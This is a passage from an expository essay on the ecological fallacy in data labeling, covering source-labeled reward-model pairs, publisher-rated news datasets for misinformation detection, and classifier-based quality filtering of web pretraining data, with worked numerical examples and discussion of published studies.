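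Errors tied to a visible feature don't average out. Suppose source A's response is labeled as preferred in all 1,000 preference pairs but is better than source B's in only 760, and that A always uses bullet points while B never does. The rule "prefer the better response" matches 760 of the labels, while "prefer bullet points" matches all 1,000. A reward model trained on these pairs is likely to learn the second rule, and more pairs of the same kind would reinforce it. If 240 labels were instead wrong at random, and bullet points were equally common in better and worse responses, the quality rule would still match 760 labels, but the bullet-point rule would do no better than chance.

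Source labels are especially prone to this problem because they depend only on the source, and sources often have a recognizable style. The usual test of a reward model, on held-out pairs, may not reveal the problem. Those pairs are also labeled by source, so a model that has learned only to recognize A will score 100 percent.

A constant bias is harmless if the developer knows about it. Aigner and Cain note that an employer can correct for a test that underrates one group by a fixed amount. Likewise, if the judge scores A's responses five points too high, a developer can subtract five points from each of those scores. But someone first has to discover the bias by checking examples from both sources with a method that doesn't share it.

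### When a source label is valid

A source label is a reasonable substitute for judging each instance when these conditions hold:

1. The source's average measures the quality that the training needs. A model's score on mathematics problems is weak evidence about the tone of its letters.
2. The average comes from enough instances, and they resemble the ones that the developer wants to label. A website may have changed owners since someone rated it, and a model's record on short questions may not carry over to long ones.
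3. Sources differ enough for the decision at hand. Keeping or dropping instances requires that most of a source's instances fall on the same side of the quality bar. Labeling preference pairs requires a gap in means that is large compared with the spread of the difference between two responses to the same prompt.
4. No affordable instance judgment would change many of the decisions. If one would, the developer should combine it with the source's mean, giving each the weight that its accuracy deserves.
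5. The label's errors don't follow a feature that the model can see and learn. Removing an obvious marker such as bullet points helps, but a model may recognize the source by subtler signs. A safer check is to test the trained model on pairs from a single source, where recognizing the source is no help.
6. The developer can tolerate the expected errors, both the bad instances that get in and the good ones that are lost, including when the losses fall mainly on one language, topic or group of authors.
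7. The dataset records that the label came from the source. Otherwise, someone who reuses the data may take a forecast for the result of an examination.

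## News articles labelled by their publisher

Researchers who build misinformation detectors need large collections of articles labelled as reliable or unreliable. Judging each article takes time and expertise, so they often give every article the credibility rating of its publisher. For example, *NELA-GT-2020* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021) contains 1,779,127 articles that 519 news sources published in 2020. Each source has a label of reliable, mixed or unreliable, based on its score for factual reporting from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website where volunteers rate news publishers. The dataset has no ratings of individual articles.

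Gruppi and colleagues chose Media Bias/Fact Check partly because its ratings are free. NewsGuard, another widely used rater, charges for access. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* explains that NewsGuard scores sites on nine criteria, such as whether they publish false content and whether they correct their errors. Sites that score below 60 out of 100 count as unreliable.

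### Claims, articles and publishers

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, distinguish three levels at which experts can label misinformation.

| Level | What the expert judges | Cost | What the label assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement | Expert work for every statement | The statement can be judged without its context |
| Article | A whole document | Expert work for every article | One verdict fits all the claims in the article |
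| Publisher | A publisher's record and practices | One rating for all its articles | Articles from a better-rated publisher are more likely to be accurate |

Publisher labels are by far the cheapest. In NELA-GT-2020, one rating covers about 3,400 articles on average.

Labels for individual articles have problems too, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are popular or easy to verify, so the articles they check don't represent the news as a whole. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from FakeNewsNet, a dataset with labels from fact-checking websites. A simple program given only the words in the titles classified about 78 percent of the articles correctly, and the words it relied on most to spot unreliable ones were mainly celebrity names. A classifier can therefore learn a shortcut even when someone has judged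 every article.

Verhoeven and colleagues assume that the factuality of an article from a reliable publisher is "stochastically higher" than that of one from a less reliable publisher. For any threshold of accuracy, the reliable publisher's article is at least as likely to meet it. This is stronger than assuming a higher average, but it still allows unreliable publishers to print accurate articles. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. They considered the article reliable and very similar to what the BBC published that day, but its label is "unreliable" because of the *Daily Mail*'s rating.

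### How a classifier learns the site

Suppose a dataset contains 100 articles from site A, which has a good rating, and 100 from site B, which has a bad one. All of A's articles are labelled "reliable" and all of B's "unreliable", but 90 of A's and 60 of B's are accurate. A classifier that judged accuracy perfectly would match 90 of A's labels and only 40 of B's, or 65 percent overall, while one that only recognized which site each article came from would match every label.

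Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favors models that recognize which site an article came from. This is often easy, since a site's articles tend to share bylines, attribution lines, requests for donations and topics. The label errors are systematic, as in the earlier bullet-point example.

The usual test doesn't reveal the problem because researchers set aside a random share of the articles, so most sites appear in both the training data and the test data. A classifier that has memorized each site's rating will pass this test and do poorly only on sites that weren't in the training data.

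Zhou and colleagues tested this on the 2018 edition of NELA, with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles. They compared a simple word-based classifier with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They first split the articles at random, then split them so that no site appeared in both training and test data. In a third experiment, they used the random split again but shuffled the ratings among the sites. The labels were then unrelated to reliability, so a classifier could do well only by memorizing each site's label.

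| Classifier | Random split | Unseen sites | Shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based, titles only | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, titles only | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

With full articles, RoBERTa learned shuffled, meaningless ratings almost as well as real ones, which shows that it can memorize the sites. But Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the classifiers were bypassing the real task and just memorizing sites is a little too strong. When RoBERTa saw only titles, it did 11 points better with the real ratings than with shuffled ones. It also beat the 50 percent expected from guessing on unseen sites, so some of what it learned carried over from one site to another.

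Accuracy on sites left out of training depended heavily on which sites were in the test. Over five splits by site, the accuracy of RoBERTa with full articles ranged from below 60 percent to above 90. It did best on sites that resembled training sites with the same rating. This is a concern for detecting new unreliable sites, which may not resemble those in the training data.

Even the 80.4 percent measures how well RoBERTa predicted a publisher's rating. In the example of sites A and B, a classifier that judged every article correctly would score only 65 percent on the same kind of test. Splitting by site prevents a classifier from scoring well by memorizing sites, but measuring how well it judges articles requires article-level labels.

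To make memorization harder, Verhoeven and colleagues combined six years of NELA data, removed duplicates, and masked each publisher's references to itself, which left 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They then trained DeBERTa, another small language model, to predict the ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.48 on publishers from its training data and 0.37 on unseen ones. The gap between seen and unseen publishers grew from about 0.1 to about 0.5 when the training data contained only the most prolific publisher in each rating category. These labels are therefore much safer to train on when they come from a large and varied set of publishers.

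Training data that is varied in one respect may not be varied in another. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained the model on articles from left-leaning and centrist publishers and tested it on articles from right-leaning ones, its score fell from 0.56 to 0.19.

### How often the labels are wrong

For *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022) collected about 14,600 Twitter threads on COVID-19 vaccines whose first tweet referred to a rated news source, and gave each thread that source's label. When they labeled two samples by hand, they found that the source label was wrong for 44 of 256 tweets in one sample (17 percent) and 23 of 150 in the other (15 percent). They considered this a good match, but at these error rates, more than 2,000 of the 14,600 threads would have the wrong label.

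The labels can be wrong because an unreliable site may publish an accurate article, or a tweet may link to an article to dispute it. The second error also matters for training data from forums and social media, where people often quote a bad source to criticize it.

Sharma and colleagues started with the source labels and looked for the ones most likely to be wrong. They flagged a label if a classifier was unsure about the tweet or disagreed with its label, or if the tweet's author belonged to a group of users who mostly shared sources of the opposite kind. This caught 84 percent of the wrong labels in the larger sample, but about 60 percent of the labels it flagged were correct. A detector trained on the refined labels scored 0.82 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.77 for one trained on the original labels.

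Verhoeven and colleagues checked 157 articles by hand and judged 30 of them not credible. Of those 30, 26 came from publishers that Media Bias/Fact Check lists as questionable or as promoting conspiracies or pseudoscience. An article that isn't credible is therefore very likely to come from a badly rated publisher, but most articles from such publishers may still be credible. If these publishers supplied half the sample, about two thirds of their articles passed the check. A developer who dropped these publishers would then remove most of the bad articles, along with a larger number of acceptable ones.

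The labels may have worked better in the Twitter study because all the tweets were about vaccines. Verhoeven and colleagues found that conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers spread misinformation almost entirely on the topics that had earned their rating. A site rated badly for its vaccine coverage could well report a football match accurately.

### Effect per view and reach

A publisher's rating can also be correct without showing how each story affects readers. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, studied which stories had made Americans less willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine. In experiments with a total of 18,725 participants, they showed people headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly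 it suggested that the vaccine was harmful, whether or not the headline was true.

They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook from January to March 2021, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link. They compared links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged vaccine-skeptical links.

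Each view of a flagged link did more damage than a view of an unflagged skeptical link. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, false claims about the vaccine lowered intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. But flagged links received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. Multiplying those 8.7 million views by 1.5 points and dividing by Facebook's 233 million US users gives roughly 0.06 points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05. The estimate for the unflagged skeptical links was 2.28 points per user, about 46 times as much. Since each view of these links had a smaller effect, they must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million.

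Many of the unflagged stories came from mainstream publishers. The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The headline was factual, and the article said the cause of death was uncertain. But many people see only the headline, and this one suggested that the vaccine had killed the doctor.

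A story can therefore mislead readers without being false. A filter based on publisher ratings would have kept the *Tribune* story, and so would a fact-checker who asked only whether its statements were true. Domains with low credibility ratings received 5.1 percent of the views, so removing them all would have left most of the exposure. To catch such stories, someone has to ask what readers are likely to conclude from them. David Rand, a co-author of the study, advised headline writers to do the same.

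The 46-fold figure is an estimate of intentions, and Allen and colleagues had to extrapolate from 130 headlines to more than 13,000 links. Also, someone who sees ten such headlines may not react ten times as strongly as someone who sees one. Still, the gap in views is so large that these uncertainties are unlikely to reverse the result.

Training data has no view counts, but the number of copies of a story may play a similar role. Verhoeven and colleagues found that about 1.5 million of the 6.7 million articles they had relabeled were duplicates. A slightly misleading article that appears on hundreds of sites could influence a model more than a blatant falsehood that appears once.

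### Agreement among raters

Publisher ratings are of little use if they depend mainly on who did the rating. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. They then combined the sets into a single score for each of 11,520 domains, using statistical estimates to fill in the many missing ratings. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 of the domains, while a group of professional fact-checkers had rated only 60.

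The raters agreed more about which publishers are better than about where to draw the line between reliable and unreliable. With a cutoff of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, 80 percent of the domains rated by the fact-checkers would count as unreliable, but only 29 percent of those rated by another organization, Ad Fontes Media. This is partly because the fact-checkers had mostly rated poor sites. But raters also disagreed about individual publishers. The fact-checkers gave the news site Common Dreams 0.03, while Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.75.

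The agreement is good evidence that publishers differ in quality, but it isn't evidence about how much one publisher's articles differ from each other. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that domain ratings assume uniform quality within a domain, which they say is "rarely (and perhaps never) the case". Under that assumption, every *Chicago Tribune* article would get the newspaper's score of 0.87 on their combined scale. They also note that low-quality sites often reproduce articles from better sources, such as the Associated Press, so the same text can be labeled "reliable" on one site and "unreliable" on another.

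### When only the source is known

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, used 40.3 million tweets from the 2024 US election campaign to study how the social network X recommends posts. They labeled tweets by the domains they linked to because, they argue, when X first recommends a tweet, there is no verdict yet on whether its claims are true, but the credibility of the linked site is already known.

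This is a good argument for using the source early on. The labels also suit the study's purpose, because Li and Gao compared the average spread of tweets linking to low- and high-credibility sites and didn't need to know whether any particular tweet was false. But the labels covered only about 2.2 percent of the tweets, mainly because few tweets contained links. The text of a tweet is also available from the start, so a platform could combine the source's rating with a quick judgment of the content.

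Developers who assemble training data usually have more time, since an article may be months or years old when they collect it and fact-checkers may already have examined its main claims. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest training misinformation detectors first on a large, varied set of articles with publisher labels, then on a smaller set with careful labels for individual articles. Some quality classifiers for web text also learn from examples chosen by source, but developers use these classifiers to select training data for general-purpose models.

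Larger language models may already have information about many publishers' reputations. Verhoeven and colleagues gave about 28,000 articles to two reasoning models, which generate written reasoning before answering. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.46 and DeepSeek's model 0.52, against 0.41 for a much smaller model the researchers had trained. The larger models' reasoning often mentioned publishers quoted in the articles and relied on prior information about them. The correct answers in this test were publisher ratings, so a model could score well by recalling reputations without judging the articles.

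## Web pages graded by likeness to trusted sources

Developers who filter web text for pretraining also start from sources they trust, but they score each page separately. They train a quality classifier to tell documents in a trusted collection from ordinary web pages, then keep the web pages that score highest. This can keep good pages from obscure sites and remove bad ones from famous sites. But the score measures likeness to the trusted collection, which isn't the same as quality.

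### From Reddit votes to a classifier

OpenAI used readers' votes to choose the training pages for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, thought it would be too expensive to have people filter a full web crawl, so they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, if the link had earned at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes). After cleaning, 45 million links yielded slightly over 8 million documents, which they named WebText. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the votes as a rough sign that other users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny". Because people voted on individual links, the votes were a crude judgment of each page, though not of its value for training.

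With GPT-3, WebText itself became a trusted source. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by similarity to WebText and other reference collections, which reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The developers also trained on the reference collections directly and gave them extra weight. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered crawl.

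*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1 percent of the web domains in a public copy of WebText supplied 75 percent of its documents. The BBC supplied the most, and the *Daily Mail* came ninth with 58,000. The news dataset discussed earlier labeled an accurate *Daily Mail* article "unreliable" because of its publisher's rating, but a classifier trained on WebText treats the newspaper's articles as examples of high quality.

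### How a source label becomes a page score

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description, since OpenAI hadn't released it. Their version works in five steps:

1. Take 240 million words from trusted collections (a third each from the WebText copy, Wikipedia and books) and label every document positive. Take 240 million words from Common Crawl and label every document negative. Nobody reads the documents.
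2. Turn each document into counts of its words and short phrases.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each word or phrase a weight. The weight is positive if the phrase points to the trusted collections and negative if it points to the crawl.
4. Add up the weights for a new page and convert the sum into a score between 0 and 1.
5. Keep the pages with high scores.

For example, suppose "according to" appears in 30 of every 1,000 trusted documents and 10 of every 1,000 crawled ones, while "click here" appears in 5 and 50. The ratios of trusted to crawled frequency are 3 and 0.1, and a simple classifier would multiply the ratios for the phrases a page contains. A page with only "according to" has a ratio of 3, which gives a score of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A page with both phrases has a ratio of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and a score of 0.23. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, but it also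 combines the evidence from each phrase into one score.

The rebuilt classifier identified which side a document came from 91.7 percent of the time. As with the news classifiers, this figure measures how well it recognizes sources, not how well it judges quality.

Many of the training labels are wrong, since some crawled pages are as good as anything in the trusted collections. If a tenth of the crawl consisted of pages just like the trusted ones, the highest possible score would fall to about 0.91, but an ideal classifier would still rank the pages in the same order. Differences between trusted and crawled pages that have nothing to do with quality, such as topic or tone, are more serious than the wrong labels because the classifier learns these differences too, as with the bullet points in the earlier example.

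GPT-3's developers used a random threshold instead of a fixed cutoff, as *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes. Their rule draws a number for each page from a Pareto distribution and keeps the page if the number exceeds 1 minus the page's score. If the distribution starts at zero, the chance of keeping a page is (2 − score)^−α, where a higher α makes the filter stricter.

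| Page's score | Chance of keeping it, α = 3 | Chance of keeping it, α = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.6% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.2% |

GPT-3 used an α of 9. *The Pile* (2021), a public dataset, used 3, and its own classifier kept 24 percent of pages at that setting and 6 percent at 9. At either setting, a few pages that look nothing like the trusted collections get in by chance, which preserves some variety. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* compared models trained on equal amounts of text filtered at different settings. According to Gururangan and colleagues, aggressive filtering made the models worse at benchmark tasks.

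*CCNet* (2019) measured how closely web pages resembled Wikipedia, using small language models trained on Wikipedia in 48 languages. It scored each page by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and treated pages with lower perplexity as better.

### Whose writing scored highest

Gururangan and colleagues applied their version of such a filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers to see whose writing it favors. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher on a 100-point scale than those about food. Articles that used words such as "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and doubling an article's length added 9 points.

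Newspapers from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, had higher average scores, but each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, average scores were 1 point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with college degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Together, the factors accounted for 14 percent of the variation in scores among schools.

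These results show that the filter would tend to remove more writing from poorer and more rural places. But they are group-level results, because the study compared each newspaper's average score with figures for its school, ZIP code or county. It doesn't follow that richer students within a school write higher-scoring articles.

The scores also had little to do with other standards of quality. News outlets with good and bad ratings for factual accuracy received similar scores. Across 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the filter's score had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grade and was much more closely related to the essay question. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below Pulitzer-winning nonfiction, and even below amateur fan fiction. Such a filter may help remove spam, but passing it is no evidence that a page is accurate.

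### Different examples of good text

If the score measures likeness to the positive examples, developers can change what it rewards by changing those examples. *DataComp-LM* (2024), or DCLM, is a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. DCLM used about 200,000 positive examples, drawn from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with responses, and from high-scoring posts on "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The negative examples were random web pages that had already passed some simple cleaning rules.

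They kept the top 10 percent of pages and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them, then repeated this with more conventional positive examples. The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Positive examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instructions with responses, and ELI5 posts | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
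| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 |

A model of the same size scored 36.9 when trained on RefinedWeb, a web dataset that relies on simple rules instead of a quality classifier. Selecting for likeness to Wikipedia may therefore have been worse than using no classifier, although the RefinedWeb pages didn't come from exactly the same pool. Forum posts and instruction data are no more reputable than an encyclopedia, but they may have worked better because they explain things and answer questions, which many of the benchmark tasks also require.

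More direct uses of reputation also did poorly. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, keeping the 20 percent of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how likely other pages are to link to them, lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1. The developers also tried replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books and other well-regarded collections. The replacement helped when the web text was poorly filtered, but it lowered the score of DCLM's own selection from 31.1 to 29.9. The tasks mostly test language understanding, so they may not measure what a collection of computer code adds.

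Human judgment of individual pages didn't identify the most useful data either. Sixteen AI students and professors rated 499 pages as good or bad for training, with three ratings per page. A filter that asks a language model whether a page is helpful matched their ratings most closely, but models trained on its selection scored about 28.5, while those trained on the selections of several classifiers scored more than 31. The developers suggest that human curators may choose too narrow a range of pages. If so, this is the reverse of the ecological fallacy, because variety is a property of the whole set and a rater who sees one page at a time can't judge it.

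*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) replaced source labels with an AI judge's ratings. The developers had Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, focusing on what is taught up to middle school. They trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings, applied it to 15 trillion tokens of web text and kept pages that scored at least 3. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, contains 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on it scored 37 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 57 percent on ARC, a set of science questions, compared with 33 and 46 percent for a model trained on the unfiltered text.

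The selection also changed the mix of topics. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education and history and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on it predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better, but did worse on general web text and social media.

DCLM did better than FineWeb-Edu, even though DCLM's classifier learned from source labels and FineWeb-Edu's from ratings of individual pages. When DCLM's developers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens of each dataset, the models scored 48.9 and 41.9, respectively. The two datasets also differ in how their developers extracted text and removed duplicates, so the classifiers may not explain the whole gap. Still, a page's rating is only as useful as the question the judge answers, and "Is this educational?" may be a worse question than "Does this look like a clear answer?"

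Developers can also combine the two kinds of label. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used the DCLM classifier together with its own, whose positive examples were 190,000 machine-written documents, labeled good by source, and 10,000 web pages that an AI judge had rated highly. Another option is to test a source before trusting it. *MiniCPM4* (2025) added candidate data to the last steps of training a nearly finished model, measured how much the model improved, and used the results to choose positive examples for its classifier. This method relies on a source's measured effect instead of its reputation, but it still judges the source as a whole.

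### Removing noise

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested the usual explanation for why these filters work and found it mostly wrong. According to that explanation, a developer would ideally train on the trusted collection, but it is too small, so the filter finds more text like it.

They built classifiers with several trusted sets, including a set of mathematical web pages, ELI5 posts combined with OpenHermes, and OpenOrca, a set of instructions with responses. They used each classifier to select from a large web dataset, kept different fractions of the pages, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. With the mathematics set, however, very strict filtering reduced accuracy, probably because the pages became too specialized.

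As the filter became stricter, the models first got better at predicting the trusted set, then worse. With OpenOrca and one other set, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text, even though benchmark accuracy was still rising. If the filter worked by finding text like the trusted set, the models should have kept getting better at predicting it.

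The explanation lies in the ratio behind the score. An ideal classifier gives a page the score

score = ratio / (ratio + 1)

ratio = how common such text is in the trusted set / how common it is on the web

Suppose one kind of page makes up 2 percent of the trusted set and 1 percent of the web, and another makes up 0.5 percent of the trusted set and 0.05 percent of the web. The ratios of trusted share to web share are 2 and 10, so the filter ranks the second kind higher, even though the first is four times as common in the trusted set. A strict filter therefore selects pages unlike the rest of the web and drops much of what is typical of the trusted set.

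The classifier in effect also filters the trusted set, because it scores some trusted documents much higher than others even though all of them start with the same label. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one such set into ten groups by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. They then fine-tuned a larger model on the same amount of text from either the top tenth or the whole set, and only the top tenth improved accuracy on ARC-Easy.

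They also compared the filter with a method designed to imitate the trusted set by sampling web text in the same proportions. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, models trained with the imitation method predicted OpenOrca better than those trained with the filter but did worse on the benchmark. Imitation worked better only when the trusted set consisted of the benchmark's own questions.

In their most striking result, a model trained on filtered data beat one trained on the trusted set, though that trusted set was itself filtered web text. They needed a trusted set large enough to train on, so they used the top 20 percent of the web dataset, as ranked by the OpenOrca classifier. They then trained a second classifier with this set as its positive examples and kept the top 1 percent of pages. A model trained on the 20 percent reached 50.1 percent accuracy, and one trained on the final selection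 reached 53.8 percent. The result shows that a second, much stricter round of filtering helped, but not that filtered web pages beat a large collection that people had carefully written or chosen.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad text, and advise against trying to isolate a tiny "golden" subset. Their conclusion fits the evidence that strict filters don't reproduce the trusted set, but it fits less well with their own benchmark results, which mostly kept improving as the filter became stricter. A filter that keeps 1 percent of pages removes much more than bad text. It may be selecting pages that match the benchmark in style and subject, which would raise scores without making the text better for every purpose.

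They tried to separate these possibilities with another test of quality. They argue that, because clean text is easier to learn from, a model trained on a cleaner dataset should sometimes predict even a dirtier dataset better than a model trained on the dirtier one. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the words of some documents, but it didn't hold for the classifier's quality levels, which suggests that the classifier's scores partly reflect style or subject.

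### The same page in Wikipedia style

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar classifiers showed larger increases. About 6 or 7 percent of the pages rose above FineWeb-Edu's cutoff. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

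FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from ratings of individual pages rather than from a rule that Wikipedia is good, so a preference for a source's style can survive even when developers stop using source labels. The AI judge that supplied the ratings may be part of the cause. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the judge did. The gap may be smaller for typical pages, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

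Some of the increase could be justified, because a well-organized explanation is more educational than a jumbled one with the same facts, and the rewriting model may have added or corrected information despite its instructions. But the experiment also suggests a security problem, because someone who wants to get a false claim into a model's training data can present it as an encyclopedia article.

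It is hard to tell whether a classifier responds to content or style, even when it is applied to a language it wasn't trained on. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, then used it to rank French web pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French. This might mean that quality looks similar in every language, but the positive examples also share formatting, which could explain the correlation instead. Turki and colleagues say they can't determine which explanation is right.

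A classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese and other languages closer to French agreed less well, at 0.71. Turki and colleagues suspect interference from similar grammar. However, this classifier also used a broader set of positive examples, while the Nordic and French ones shared a narrower set, so the choice of trusted examples may explain the difference better than the languages do.

### Choosing domains by correlation

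In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) looked for websites whose text good models predict well, without using a trusted source. Their method uses 90 public language models, so it requires no new one to choose the data.

For each web domain, they measured how well every model predicts text from that domain, then compared this with the models' benchmark results. In simplified form, a domain's score is the sum, over all pairs of models, of

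sign(error of model 1 − error of model 2) × (loss rank of model 1 − loss rank of model 2)

Error is the share of the benchmark that a model gets wrong. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the domain's text, and the model with the lowest loss has rank 1. The sign is +1 or −1. Suppose models A, B and C have benchmark errors of 20, 30 and 40 percent. If their loss ranks on one domain are 1, 2 and 3, the three pairs contribute 1, 2 and 1, for a score of 4. If their ranks on another domain are 3, 1 and 2, the pairs contribute −2, −1 and 1, for a score of −2. The method gives the first domain priority because the models that predict its text better also do better on the benchmark.

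It then takes all the text from each domain, starting with the highest-scoring, until it has enough. Finally, Thrush and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the selected text from the rest and used it to choose individual pages. This worked slightly better than using the selected domains directly.

In tests with 160-million-parameter models, the method outperformed an older selection technique on all eight benchmarks and roughly matched the DCLM classifier. In later preregistered tests with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, it beat the DCLM classifier on a pool of raw web text. The two were close on a pool that had already been heavily filtered.

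This involves two inferences that could fail, one of which is from correlation to cause. Models that predict a domain well may do well on a benchmark for some other reason, such as their size. Thrush and colleagues prove that if benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of the losses on each domain, and no weight is negative, then training on domains in proportion to their weights reduces the error most. But they estimate this relationship from existing models and have to assume that it also holds for a new one. Size may be less of a problem than this suggests, because a large model tends to predict all kinds of text better, and the method uses only the order of the domains.

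The other inference is from domains to pages, since every page in the classifier's training data gets the label of its domain, just as every article in the news datasets got its publisher's rating. It probably works better here for several reasons. The correlation for a single short page would be very noisy, and averaging over a domain removes much of that noise. The method also draws on tens of thousands of domains, too many for a small classifier to memorize easily. A wrong label does little harm, because one poor page among billions of tokens hardly affects the model. Nobody uses the label to claim that a particular page is accurate, and Thrush and colleagues tested the selected data by training models on it.

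### Using the source as context

All these methods use information about a source to decide whether to keep or drop a page. A developer could instead keep the page and put its web address at the start of the text during training. The model could then learn which addresses usually precede careful text and which precede careless text, instead of imitating both in the same way. Because it would also train on the text itself, it could learn that a generally careless site has some careful pages. This method avoids the ecological fallacy because the address doesn't label any page as good or bad.

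Training with web addresses has limits. Users rarely begin a question with an address, so the model would also need some training without them, or it might depend on a cue that users don't provide. Addresses also can't help with errors that are equally common on every site. Bad pages would still take up training time that the developer could have used for better ones.

Knowing a page's category can also improve a filter. Emami Gohari and colleagues scored pages for readability and found that pages about science, technology, education and health were harder to read than average. A single cutoff would have removed good pages on these subjects, so they set different cutoffs for different categories, while still judging each page by its own score.

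### Judging parts of a page

A page's label is also a group label, because a single page can contain a good article, a menu, an advertisement and angry comments. A developer who filters whole pages has to either keep all of this or lose the article.

Removing the worst parts of each page can help as much as choosing better pages. *DataComp-LM* compared ways of extracting text from the same kind of web data. Common Crawl's text files averaged 2,824 tokens per page, while a stricter program that removes more menus and links averaged 1,329. In one example, Common Crawl's version of a newspaper's list of flea markets included dozens of lines such as "Log In" and "Site Map". Models trained on the stricter extraction scored 24.1, compared with 20.7 for models trained on Common Crawl's text. This 3.4-point gain is larger than the 2.7 points the DCLM classifier added at the same model size, although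 the two experiments started from different data.

Judging smaller pieces isn't always better, though. C4, an older web dataset, dropped every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark. *The FineWeb Datasets* found that this rule improved results on a benchmark of everyday reasoning more than any other single C4 rule, but removed about 30 percent of the text. FineWeb's developers replaced the rule with ones for whole pages, such as dropping a page if 12 percent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Together, three such rules removed about 22 percent of the text and gave better results.

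A piece of text may also be valuable only in context. *DataComp-LM* warns that deleting short repeated passages could remove "1 stick of butter" from recipes, since the line appears on many pages. The recipe doesn't work without that line, even though the line is worthless as a separate example.

Token-level filtering can avoid this problem. Pretraining adjusts a model according to its errors in predicting each token, so a developer can leave a page intact but ignore the errors on unwanted tokens. Those tokens still serve as context, but the model isn't trained to produce them. If a page has 900 useful tokens and 100 tokens of advertising, the model is trained to predict only the 900.

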